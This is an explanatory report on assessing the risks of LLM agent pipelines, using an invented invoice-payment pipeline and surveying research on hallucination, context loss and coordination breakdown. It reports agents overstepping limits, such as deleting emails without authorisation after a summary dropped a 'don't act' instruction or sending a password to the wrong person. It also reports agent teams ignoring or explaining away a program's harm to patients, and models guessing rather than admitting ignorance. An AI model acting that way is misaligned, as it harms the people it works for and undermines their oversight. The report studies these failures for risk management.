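# Risk assessment of LLM agent pipelines when failure mechanisms are only partly understood

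## What must a risk assessment of an LLM agent pipeline establish?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. An LLM agent pipeline links several calls to such models with ordinary software, so that later steps use the output of earlier ones. Companies use these pipelines to process invoices, answer customers and write code. A risk assessment of a pipeline must establish what can go wrong, how often it would happen and how much harm it would do, how strong the evidence for those answers is, and whether the people responsible can accept the risk. For most machinery, engineers can do much of this work from their knowledge of how the parts fail. How language models fail is only partly understood, and this explains much of what is different about assessing LLM pipelines.

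### The parts of a pipeline

The basic operation is the model call, in which software sends the model text and the model returns text. Everything the model can work on in one call has to fit into its context window, a limited space that typically holds the instructions, the task, any documents and the results of earlier steps. A model usually keeps nothing between calls, so if a later call needs a fact, the surrounding software has to put it into the window again.

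Several other parts add text to the context window or act on the model's output. Retrieval searches a database for documents and adds them to the context. Memory is a store outside the model where the pipeline saves notes, often summaries, for later use. Tools are software functions that the model invokes by writing a structured request, such as the name of a payment function followed by an account number and an amount. The software then carries out the request, which turns the model's text into an action. An agent is a model that uses these parts in a loop, where each result affects the next step. A handoff occurs when one agent's output becomes another's input. A checker is a step that examines the work of other steps. It may be plain code, such as a test that the invoice lines add up to the total, or another model call.

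*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "agent" for systems that choose their own steps, and calls a fixed sequence of model calls a workflow. It adds that workflows suffer similar cascades of error. Real deployments mix the two, and this report uses "pipeline" for both.

A risk assessment cannot rely on testing the model alone. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong, although no component, taken on its own, appears to have failed.

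### An invoice pipeline

An invented company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and handles them with four agents. The first agent, the reader, extracts the supplier, amount, bank account, due date and order number from each invoice, which is often a scan. The matcher retrieves the purchase order and the email history with that supplier, compares them with the extracted fields and writes a short note. The checker reviews the record and the note, then either approves the payment or refers it to a person. The payer sends the money using the bank's payment tool.

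Each of three failures in this pipeline is an example of a wider class. Hallucination is output presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the material given to the model. Context loss is a failure to use information the pipeline received earlier, whether the software cut it, a summary omitted it or the model ignored it. Coordination breakdown is a failure in how agents share information, divide tasks or check one another's work.

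| Label | What happens | Class | Effect if nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | The reader invents an amount: the figure it records is not on the invoice | Hallucination | The company pays the wrong sum |
| F2 | The matcher loses an early instruction to withhold payment, such as an email about damaged goods | Context loss | The company pays a bill it meant to dispute |
| F3 | The checker takes the matcher's note as proof that a check took place | Coordination breakdown | A payment goes out that nobody has verified |

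F1 starts as a wrong number in a record and does harm only when the payer copies that number into a payment request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes this route, in which a hallucination can become an incorrect tool call and then influence later steps. A purchase order with a fixed price would expose many invented amounts, but an order for work billed by the hour might expose none. F3 removes a protection without creating an error of its own, and the company may not notice until F1 or F2 happens on the same invoice.

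Agents have made errors of this sort in simulation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, some of them on a simulated airline service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models tested, though the newest models broke the rules much less often overall.

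### Mechanism, failure mode, effect and risk

When a steel beam breaks under years of traffic, the failure mechanism is fatigue, in which repeated loading makes a crack grow. The failure mode is the fracture, and the effect is whatever results, such as a closed bridge. In the invoice pipeline, the mode for F1 is a recorded amount that the invoice does not contain, and the mechanism is the process that put it there. The scan may have been illegible and the model produced a plausible figure, or the software may have cut off the page with the total on it. These mechanisms need different repairs, but the wrong number in the record looks the same in both cases.

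Reid and colleagues define a failure mode as "the specific mechanism" by which a system can fail, which treats a failure mode and its mechanism as the same thing. This does little harm in a first list of concerns, but for language models it is better to distinguish the two, because a company can observe and count a failure mode for years without knowing its mechanism.

Risk is broader than any of these. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guideline ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and says that people usually express it in terms of sources, events, consequences and likelihood. "Effect" here means a departure from what was expected, not the result of one failure. The guideline allows likelihood to be either a measured frequency or someone's judgement, so a reader should ask which of the two a number in a risk table represents.

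A common measure of risk multiplies the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations. Pan and colleagues use this measure but warn that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. One hundred payments each wrong by $50 and a single payment wrong by $5,000 give the same total loss, but few finance directors would treat them alike. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare, severe failures.

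### Identification, analysis and evaluation

ISO divides risk assessment into three steps, which in practice people repeat as they learn more.

1. **Identification** finds and describes the risks. F1, F2 and F3 belong to its output for the invoice pipeline, and so would a wrong bank account or a duplicate payment. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet method, is one common way to organise the list.
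2. **Analysis** asks how likely each event is, how serious its consequences are, how well existing controls work, and how confident the analyst can be in the answers. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk.
3. **Evaluation** compares the results with criteria that the organisation has set, and leads to a decision. The company may do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse more, keep its present controls or reconsider its objectives.

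The criteria should come before the analysis. The invoice company has to decide how many wrong payments a month it will tolerate, and above what sum a person must look, before it knows which answer would be convenient. It also cannot assume that a control works. The guideline notes that controls may not have the effect people assume, and under F3 the checker would still appear on every diagram of the pipeline even though it was not working as assumed.

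AI researchers call a test of a model's performance an "evaluation", as Reid and colleagues point out, whereas in risk management the word means deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A benchmark score is therefore an input to risk analysis and cannot by itself determine whether the company should let the payer send money. The company also needs a separate argument that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

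### Where partial knowledge bites

A poor understanding of the failure mechanism weakens analysis more than any other step of a risk assessment. Engineers who study fatigue can load a sample far beyond its working stress, count the cycles until it breaks, and use a known relation between stress and life to estimate how long the part will last in service. They can apply the laboratory result to a real bridge because they understand the mechanism. That understanding also tells them which conditions to measure, such as load and corrosion, and which they can ignore.

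No comparable relation exists for F1. Reid and colleagues judged in July 2025 that scientific understanding of the models' internal mechanisms was limited, and advised treating the models as black boxes without "a theory of assured control". Pan and colleagues are more hopeful about classical methods. They argue that failure worksheets, accelerated tests and field monitoring all still apply, provided the engineer reinterprets the terms. Stress may mean a reworded query or a corrupted input, repair may mean retraining the model or tightening a permission, and exposure may be a count of tool calls. They seem right that the methods still apply, but the engineer no longer has a law that relates the results of a harsh test to performance in ordinary service. If the reader fails on 8% of deliberately blurred scans, nobody can compute from that figure how often it will fail on clean ones.

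Evidence about an agent pipeline can also become outdated when a supplier releases an update, unlike fatigue data for a beam. Pan and colleagues want every reliability claim tied to the exact configuration in use, and the affected parts retested whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes.

One observed failure is also weak evidence about similar cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 elementary questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants, and asked each model every question six times. If the errors came from a missing skill, a model that failed one variant should tend to fail the others. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a single question correctly four times out of four. If failures on the four variants were independent, its chance of getting all four variants right four times each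 would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The observed figure was 80.5%. Across the twelve best models, the observed figure was 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than independence would predict, so failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others.

Human intuition about difficulty was also a poor guide. Models tended to do worse where people did better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across the 19 subcategories with enough questions to compare. People found counting objects and reading text in pictures easy, but these were among the tasks where models were least accurate. The test used only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and the models had no tools, so the error rates do not carry over to invoices. But the pattern suggests that a company that has tested its reader on one supplier's layout may know less than it supposes about how the reader will handle the next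 supplier's, even if the two look alike to a clerk.

### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish two sources of uncertainty. The US research laboratory PNNL describes aleatory uncertainty as the irreducible random variability of a system, and epistemic uncertainty as the analyst's state of knowledge. The next throw of a fair die involves only aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded and nobody has tested it, there is epistemic uncertainty too.

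A pipeline can produce different records from the same invoice on different runs because the software normally picks each word at random from the probabilities that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever a model allowed it and ran each task five times, but agents able to solve a task still often failed to repeat the success. Even at zero, small rounding differences remain, for example when the load on a server changes the order of its calculations.

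Variation between runs does not always matter. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tool-using tasks ten times each on six models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools but 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, since many were only a different search phrase or date format. This finding offers the invoice company little reassurance, because the payer's arguments are an amount and a bank account, and varying either one would be harmful.

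The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, divides uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. In the invoice pipeline, parameter uncertainty is not knowing the exact rate of F1 after a test on a few hundred invoices. Model uncertainty would arise if the company's calculation treated errors as independent when they may cluster by supplier. Completeness uncertainty is the possibility that the list of failure modes is missing one. A larger test of the same kind narrows the estimate for F1 but may not reveal a missing failure mode.

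Whether an error is random or fixed determines which safeguards can work. Suppose that F1 affects 1% of invoices, or 100 a month. In one version of the pipeline, every invoice has an independent 1% chance of error on each run. In another, the reader always fails on the same 100 invoices, say those from a supplier that prints last year's total beside this year's. The average error rate is the same in both versions. Now suppose the company runs the reader twice and sends any disagreement to a person. With independent errors, both runs are wrong on about one invoice a month (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), and the error goes unnoticed only if the two wrong amounts match. With fixed errors, both runs may return the same wrong amount on all 100 invoices, in which case the second run catches none of the errors.

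A measure that Rabanser and colleagues use can distinguish such cases. For each task they take the share *p* of successful runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs at every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has the same accuracy but scores 1. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that the agent is correct, because it may fail some tasks every time.

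Current models show both patterns. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in consistency to questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half to questions it answered correctly on only some runs. The best model in their test, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries but had a 92.4% chance of getting all sixteen answers in a family right. The invoice company should expect some errors that a second run would catch and others that it would not. An error that recurs on every run looks random to the company only until it knows which invoices are affected. It can then send those invoices to a clerk.

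Work on the models themselves uses the same vocabulary slightly differently. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), epistemic uncertainty refers to gaps in the model's knowledge, whereas PNNL uses the term for gaps in the analyst's. One can exist without the other, as when the reader can't interpret a supplier's odd format but the company knows that it can't. The paper's practical advice applies in either sense. An ambiguous request calls for asking whoever made it to clarify, and a missing fact calls for retrieving it or deferring the decision. The paper finds the boundary between noise and missing knowledge less clear for agents than the definitions suggest. A blurred scan is noise to the reader during extraction, but the company can ask the supplier for a better copy.

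The company can reasonably expect more from an assessment than a number for F1. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim means something only with a stated definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. For F1, the assessment would give a range of wrong amounts per 10,000 invoices, for named kinds of invoice and a named version of the pipeline. It would also describe the tests behind that range and list the suppliers and layouts that nobody has tested. ISO accepts that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, and regards this as a particular problem when the consequences are severe. In such cases it recommends combining techniques and telling decision-makers about the assumptions and exclusions behind the result.

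## Why do hallucination, context loss and coordination breakdown happen?

An assessor may know a failure's cause, its triggers, or only its rate. An assessor who knows the cause understands the process that produces the failure and can predict what will happen under untested conditions. A trigger is a condition that makes the failure more frequent, and an assessor can identify one without knowing why it has that effect. A rate is the share of examined cases in which the failure occurred. Researchers know the cause of some forms of hallucination, context loss and coordination breakdown, but for others they know only triggers or rates.

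### Why training produces false statements

Pretraining produces a base language model, which imitates the distribution of text in a very large collection. Post-training then adjusts the base model so that its answers are useful and safe. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that pretraining alone leads to a minimum rate of false statements about certain kinds of fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

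The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which some are valid (V) and the rest are errors (E), and suppose that the training text contains no errors at all. Now set a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test, by the rule that a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err for the share of the base model's own output that is false, and err_iiv for its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. Then

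err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text.

The bound comes from adding the rates of two kinds of mistake on the test, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. Each accepted error has more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, so the share of errors accepted is smaller than the probability that the model would write one of them. For the rejected statements, a calibrated model gives the whole group about the same probability as it has in the training text. Each valid statement in the group has at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest of the group's probability must fall on errors. The sum of the two rates therefore cannot exceed the model's own rate of false output by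 more than |V|/|E| + δ. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half the test.

Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than chance on the test, so err_iiv is near 1/2 and the bound on false statements is near 100%. Kalai and Vempala's rule of thumb, which the later paper recovers, is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing from the text altogether.

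Despite this result, a finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It avoids errors by giving up the calibration that the usual pretraining objective rewards. Post-training could move a model in the same direction, so hallucination that persists after post-training needs a separate explanation.

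Kalai and colleagues argue that grading encourages language models to hallucinate. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, so tuning a model to score well on them also tunes it to guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At *t* = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

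The arithmetic of the incentive is indisputable. The claim that the incentive explains most of the hallucination left in finished models is plausible but still a conjecture, because the paper reports no experiment in which a developer trained the same model under both kinds of grading.

The statistical argument is of limited help for the invoice pipeline. An invented amount (F1) contradicts the document the model was given and has nothing to do with rare facts in the training text, so the company can't get a figure for F1 by counting training facts. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model that is poor at the task. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. The argument about guessing still applies, because a model that has learned to guess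 will probably fill in a number if the total is illegible and the form has no way to record "unreadable".

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause of a hallucination in the model's internal computations. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found a circuit that makes a model decline to answer by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit, so the model answers. The model hallucinates when this suppression misfires, for instance because a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues could induce both refusals and hallucinations by intervening on the circuit, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

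The same conflict between answering and declining appears in other models. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models of modest size from five families. They used three sets of questions: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. Just before the model produced its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin an admission of ignorance. The difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

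This difference also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time on average. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41%, depending on the model). Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice to typically about 5% of the models' components. Those that push towards answering act in the earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. On this account, the model often has the information that it should decline but does not use it.

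Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give a reason for caution about such signals. They put 12,293 factual questions to each of two small models and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the question. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago has probably drawn on a real association between him and the city, the same one that lets it say correctly that he studied there. When a model makes up a birthplace for an unknown person, the answer rests on no such association.

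Detectors that read the model's internal state scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unsupported inventions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that came from a strong association. After the model was trained to refuse, its refusal rates were 82% for the inventions and 33% for the associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signals mainly show whether the model is recalling something, and are a much weaker guide to whether what it recalls is true.

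The two results are compatible. A question with no answer leaves a trace inside the model, but a familiar wrong answer may leave very little. If this also holds for documents, which neither study tested, the reader would be most dangerous on invoices from regular suppliers. It could record the usual monthly amount instead of the printed one, with no internal sign of the error. Both studies also used models far smaller than the best current ones, and it is not known whether large commercial models share these circuits in detail.

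### Hallucinated actions

Agents can hallucinate in their actions as well as in their statements. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish hallucinated actions from other wrong ones. An action is hallucinated if it contradicts the task instructions, the history of what the agent has already done, or what the agent currently observes. For example, clicking a button that isn't on the screen is a hallucination, while opening the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the software is an ordinary mistake.

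The researchers reviewed failures in existing tests of agents and identified six situations that seemed to set off hallucinations. These include an unreachable goal, an incomplete instruction, a question outside the agent's task, and a screen that did not change as expected. In one case, an agent had to send new passwords to two colleagues. Its click on the second colleague's name failed, so the first colleague's conversation stayed open. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent the second colleague's password to the first.

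Hallucinations are hard to reproduce because each run takes a different path. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze each run just before the critical step, saved everything the agent could see, and asked different models for the next action. Models from 2024 and 2025 hallucinated in about 26% to 44% of these frozen situations. The rate varied more with the situation than with the model. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59% of cases with an unreachable goal and in none with a pop-up advertisement.

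A company should not expect these failure rates in service, because the researchers chose moments when failure was likely, the models are now old, and another language model did the marking, agreeing with human markers on about 76% of a sample. The benchmark's contribution is a list of triggers. For the reader, the counterparts would be a missing total, a required field that the supplier never prints, and a page that failed to load.

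### Context that the software removes

Context loss is easiest to explain when the software cuts the text. To fit a long history into the context window, the software may keep only the latest messages or replace the history with a summary, which engineers call compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the model then works from the shortened version, and whatever the software discarded no longer reaches it in later steps. If the matcher receives only the five latest emails from a supplier and the sixth contains the instruction to withhold payment, F2 is certain, and predicting it doesn't require a theory of neural networks.

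A summary is harder to predict because it keeps some things and drops others. *KVMem* (2026) argues that no summary can be safe in general. Any summary that discards information will be identical for some histories that differ. If a later question depends on that difference, the agent cannot answer it from the summary. Avoiding this would require knowing in advance what later steps will need.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured the loss of side constraints during compaction. Side constraints are instructions about how to do a task that leave its goal unchanged. In the first experiment, an agent was asked to suggest which emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction and a message that told it only to carry on, it deleted emails in 30 of them.

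The summary had dropped the constraint in 28 of the 30 sessions with an unauthorised deletion. But it had dropped the constraint in 75 of the 100 sessions overall, so losing the instruction led to a deletion a little over a third of the time. When the constraint survived, deletions occurred in 2 of 25 sessions. Losing an instruction therefore makes a violation much more likely, but keeping it doesn't rule one out.

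In the main test, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none. The length of the history had a strong effect. In one setting, about 90% of constraints survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and fewer survived as it grew towards 100,000. The commercial model GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest that constraints are lost because the goal of summarisation is to preserve the objective, the state of the work and the next steps.

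Other studies find much less damage. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models with million-token context windows on long, realistic tasks. Their scores barely changed whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that the effect depends on the task: after later compactions, search performance got worse and coding performance improved. The studies probably disagree because they measure different things. A benchmark score measures whether the agent finished the job, and a summary that preserves the goal and the next steps is well suited to that, but the agent can still break a side constraint along the way.

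F2 is a side constraint of this kind. The matcher's job is to compare the invoice with the order, and an email about damaged goods only changes what should happen afterwards. The matcher's note is also a summary, even if the software never compacts anything, so the instruction can disappear there too. A company that checks only whether the notes describe the order correctly would see good results while losing emails that should change what happens next.

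### Text that is present but unused

A model can also fail to use text that is still in its context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this with six kinds of task, such as writing a function or solving an arithmetic problem. They split each complete instruction into a general request and separate details, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they received the whole instruction at once, and 65% when they received the same information piece by piece.

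As a control, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces in a single message, to separate the effect of gradual delivery from that of rewording. They then divided the loss into a drop in aptitude, meaning performance in the best runs, and a rise in unreliability, meaning the gap between the best and worst runs on the same task. Aptitude fell only a little, while unreliability grew a great deal. Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and hold on to their earlier attempts when new details contradicted them. The study does not establish what inside the models produces these patterns in their output, and all fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier.

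More recent work shows that input length still affects accuracy. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options, alongside two general language models. On one set of tasks, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. All three models used evidence least when it was near the middle of the input, a pattern already reported for earlier models.

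Longer inputs harm some abilities more than others. In a small pilot with one open model, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) put irrelevant prose in front of arithmetic problems. The arithmetic error rate stayed between 3.5% and 6% regardless of the amount of prose. But the model increasingly left out a required answer line, which a test of the arithmetic alone would have missed. The share of responses with either fault rose from roughly 10% at 32,000 tokens to roughly 30% at 63,000.

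On long tasks, the number of steps may affect an agent's success more than the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps, with their history unmodified, compressed, or padded with extra text. With unmodified history, each doubling in the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. With compressed history, each doubling halved the odds. Padding lowered performance overall but barely changed the rate of decline. Longer input may lower an agent's success on tasks of any length, while each further dependent step adds another chance to go wrong.

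The content of the history also matters. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four large open models gave up, or gave an uncertain wrong answer, long before they had filled their context windows. This became more likely as failed searches accumulated in the history, and telling the models to keep looking made almost no difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history that still contained the relevant information. Most of them lost track of the original objective and repeated themselves, rather than simply failing to find a fact.

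It is fairly clear that a model is more likely to leave text unused when the input is long, the evidence is in the middle, the task has many dependent steps, instructions arrive in pieces, or the input includes a record of earlier failures. These experiments change the input and count the errors, so they do not identify the process inside the model that leaves an instruction unused or predict which instruction will be next. A bigger window would stop the matcher's software from cutting the email about damaged goods, but it might also put that email in the middle of a hundred others, where the model is more likely to miss it.

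### Information that never reaches the agent

Coordination can break down because the agent that makes a decision lacks a fact that another agent has. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that an agent can be sure of acting correctly exactly when one action is right in every situation it cannot tell apart from the current one. If there are *k* such situations and no action is right in more than one, the best guaranteed chance of success is 1/*k*. More reasoning cannot improve this chance, and neither can more agents if they only talk to one another and none of them can tell the situations apart.

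In the accompanying experiment, a model had to name the current value of a setting that three teams had changed, reverted and changed again. It was right on all 40 tasks when the last event was visible. When that event was hidden, three different histories produced the same log, so guessing would get about 13 tasks right. The model scored between 12 and 17 with longer reasoning, majority votes or separate reviewer roles. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40.

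The checker in the invoice pipeline sees only the record and the matcher's note. If the note omits the email about damaged goods, the checker cannot distinguish an invoice on hold from one that is ready to pay, even with a better model. Referring the invoice to a person is acceptable in both cases, so the checker could be safe by referring every invoice, but that would defeat the purpose of the pipeline. The theorem also concerns what can be guaranteed, not how often errors occur. If one invoice in 200 is on hold, a checker that approves every invoice is still right 99.5% of the time.

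Agents often lack a fact that they could get by requesting it. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave one model all the information for a puzzle, then split the same information between two copies of that model and let them exchange messages. The "tax" is the difference in score. They measured it on 32 tasks, such as finding a path through a grid, and on 11 models from seven providers, with 50 runs for each combination. A single model with all the information could usually solve the tasks, so the loss came from having to work together. The weakest models lost about half their score, and stronger models lost a smaller share.

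The transcripts of failed runs showed four recurring faults. Agents stated facts that neither had been given, did not ask for information they lacked, did not combine their information before deciding, and accepted a partner's answer without reworking it. To test whether these faults caused the losses, the researchers added an instruction against each one. Together, the four instructions recovered about 38% of the lost score (±14 points). The other three instructions, without the one to rework answers, recovered about 10%, though with a similar margin. This is direct evidence that unchecked acceptance, which is what happens in F3, causes some of the loss. But the evidence comes from pairs of agents solving artificial puzzles, and more than half of the loss remained with all four instructions in place.

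A deeper explanation is that models do not keep track of what their partners know. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, looked for this in 242 recorded runs that other researchers had labelled as failures of alignment between agents. They could turn only 39 of these into a clear question about what a partner knew and what the agent should therefore have done. Many of the others involved problems with tools or message formats, or were too ambiguous to use. The explanation seems to fit some coordination failures but is a conjecture about the rest.

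### Agreement and responsibility

Agents that have all the facts may still go wrong by conforming to one another, though the evidence for this is thinner. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite work by Wynn and colleagues (2025) on agents that debate a question, in which pressure to agree could suppress a correct minority view. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising agents on 100 forecasting questions. They had predicted how each design would go wrong, and three of the five predictions held. The differences between pairs of designs were too small to be statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. They note that there is no established way to infer from a team's design which failures it will have.

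Diffusion of responsibility has better support. The term comes from studies of human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude models. In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the data made it impossible to do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

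With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company could not have predicted the gaps on either task from tests of a single agent, or the gaps on the second task from those on the first. These results do not follow the pattern Sun and colleagues found in puzzles, where weaker models did worse.

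To find the mechanism, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned part, and when they saw a problem elsewhere they often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

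That figure is uncertain. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The three behaviours were also not assigned at random, so they could partly reflect something else that differed between runs. An intervention helps address this. When the manager gave one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program and the authority to change any part of it, the average score rose by 26 points, and the same behaviours accounted for 76% of the gain. On the recommender, however, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues have good evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused most of the gap on one task, but rather weak evidence on the recommender.

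The checker is vulnerable to both conformity and diffusion of responsibility. It may read the matcher's confident note and reach the same conclusion, or it may treat the comparison with the purchase order as the matcher's job and skip it. In the sepsis experiment, ordinary review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

### What each level of knowledge allows an assessor to predict

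Hallucination, context loss and coordination breakdown each have some mechanisms that are better understood than others. Context loss, for example, includes the best understood mechanism in all three classes and also one of the more obscure.

| Form of failure | What is known | What an assessor can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination of rare facts from training | Cause, for base models | Rare facts will go wrong more often than common ones |
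| Hallucination about a supplied document or screen (F1) | Triggers | Missing, unreadable or unexpected content will raise the rate |
| Context loss by cutting (F2) | Cause | Exactly which messages will disappear |
| Context loss by summarising (F2) | Cause of loss in general; triggers for what goes missing | Side constraints in long histories are at high risk |
| Context loss with the text present (F2) | Triggers | Longer input and more steps will make it worse |
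| Coordination breakdown from a fact the agent cannot see | Cause | Which decisions no agent can be sure to get right |
| Coordination breakdown from unasked questions or unchecked answers (F3) | Triggers, with a partly tested cause | Splitting information between agents will usually cost accuracy |
| Coordination breakdown from diffusion of responsibility (F3) | Observed rates on a few tasks; a well-supported cause on one | That a gap may exist, but not its size |
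| Coordination breakdown from conformity (F3) | A few observations | Very little |

When the cause of a failure is known, a company can predict the failure before running a test. Suppose the invoice company's software passes the matcher only the 20 latest emails from each supplier. The company searches its mailbox and finds that, in a typical month, 50 invoices are subject to an instruction to withhold payment, and that for 8 of them the instruction is older than the supplier's 20 latest emails. The matcher will miss the instruction for those 8 invoices, whichever model it uses. The company can work out from the cause which invoices will be affected, but it still has to count them to know how often the failure will happen.

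Knowing what triggers a failure helps the assessor decide what to test and predict whether the failure rate will rise or fall. The company can test the reader on invoices with no printed total, and the matcher on suppliers with long histories, because failures are more likely in those cases. But it cannot assume that a trigger will have as large an effect in its own pipeline as it had elsewhere. The finding that an agent deleted emails in 30 sessions in 100 comes from one model, one summarising prompt and one mailbox. A test made up entirely of difficult cases will also overstate the failure rate in ordinary use, unless the company knows what share of its invoices are difficult and weights the results to match.

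A rate supports a forecast only while conditions stay the same. If the company checks 2,000 ordinary invoices and finds 12 invented amounts, it can expect around 60 in a month of 10,000, give or take sampling error. That estimate assumes that the suppliers, model and instructions don't change. If the company replaces the reader's model in March, it can't use February's rate to predict the number of wrong amounts in April. For F3, the company may not even have a rate, because an unwarranted approval looks like any other until a wrong invoice gets through.

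## How are failure modes identified, and how complete is the list?

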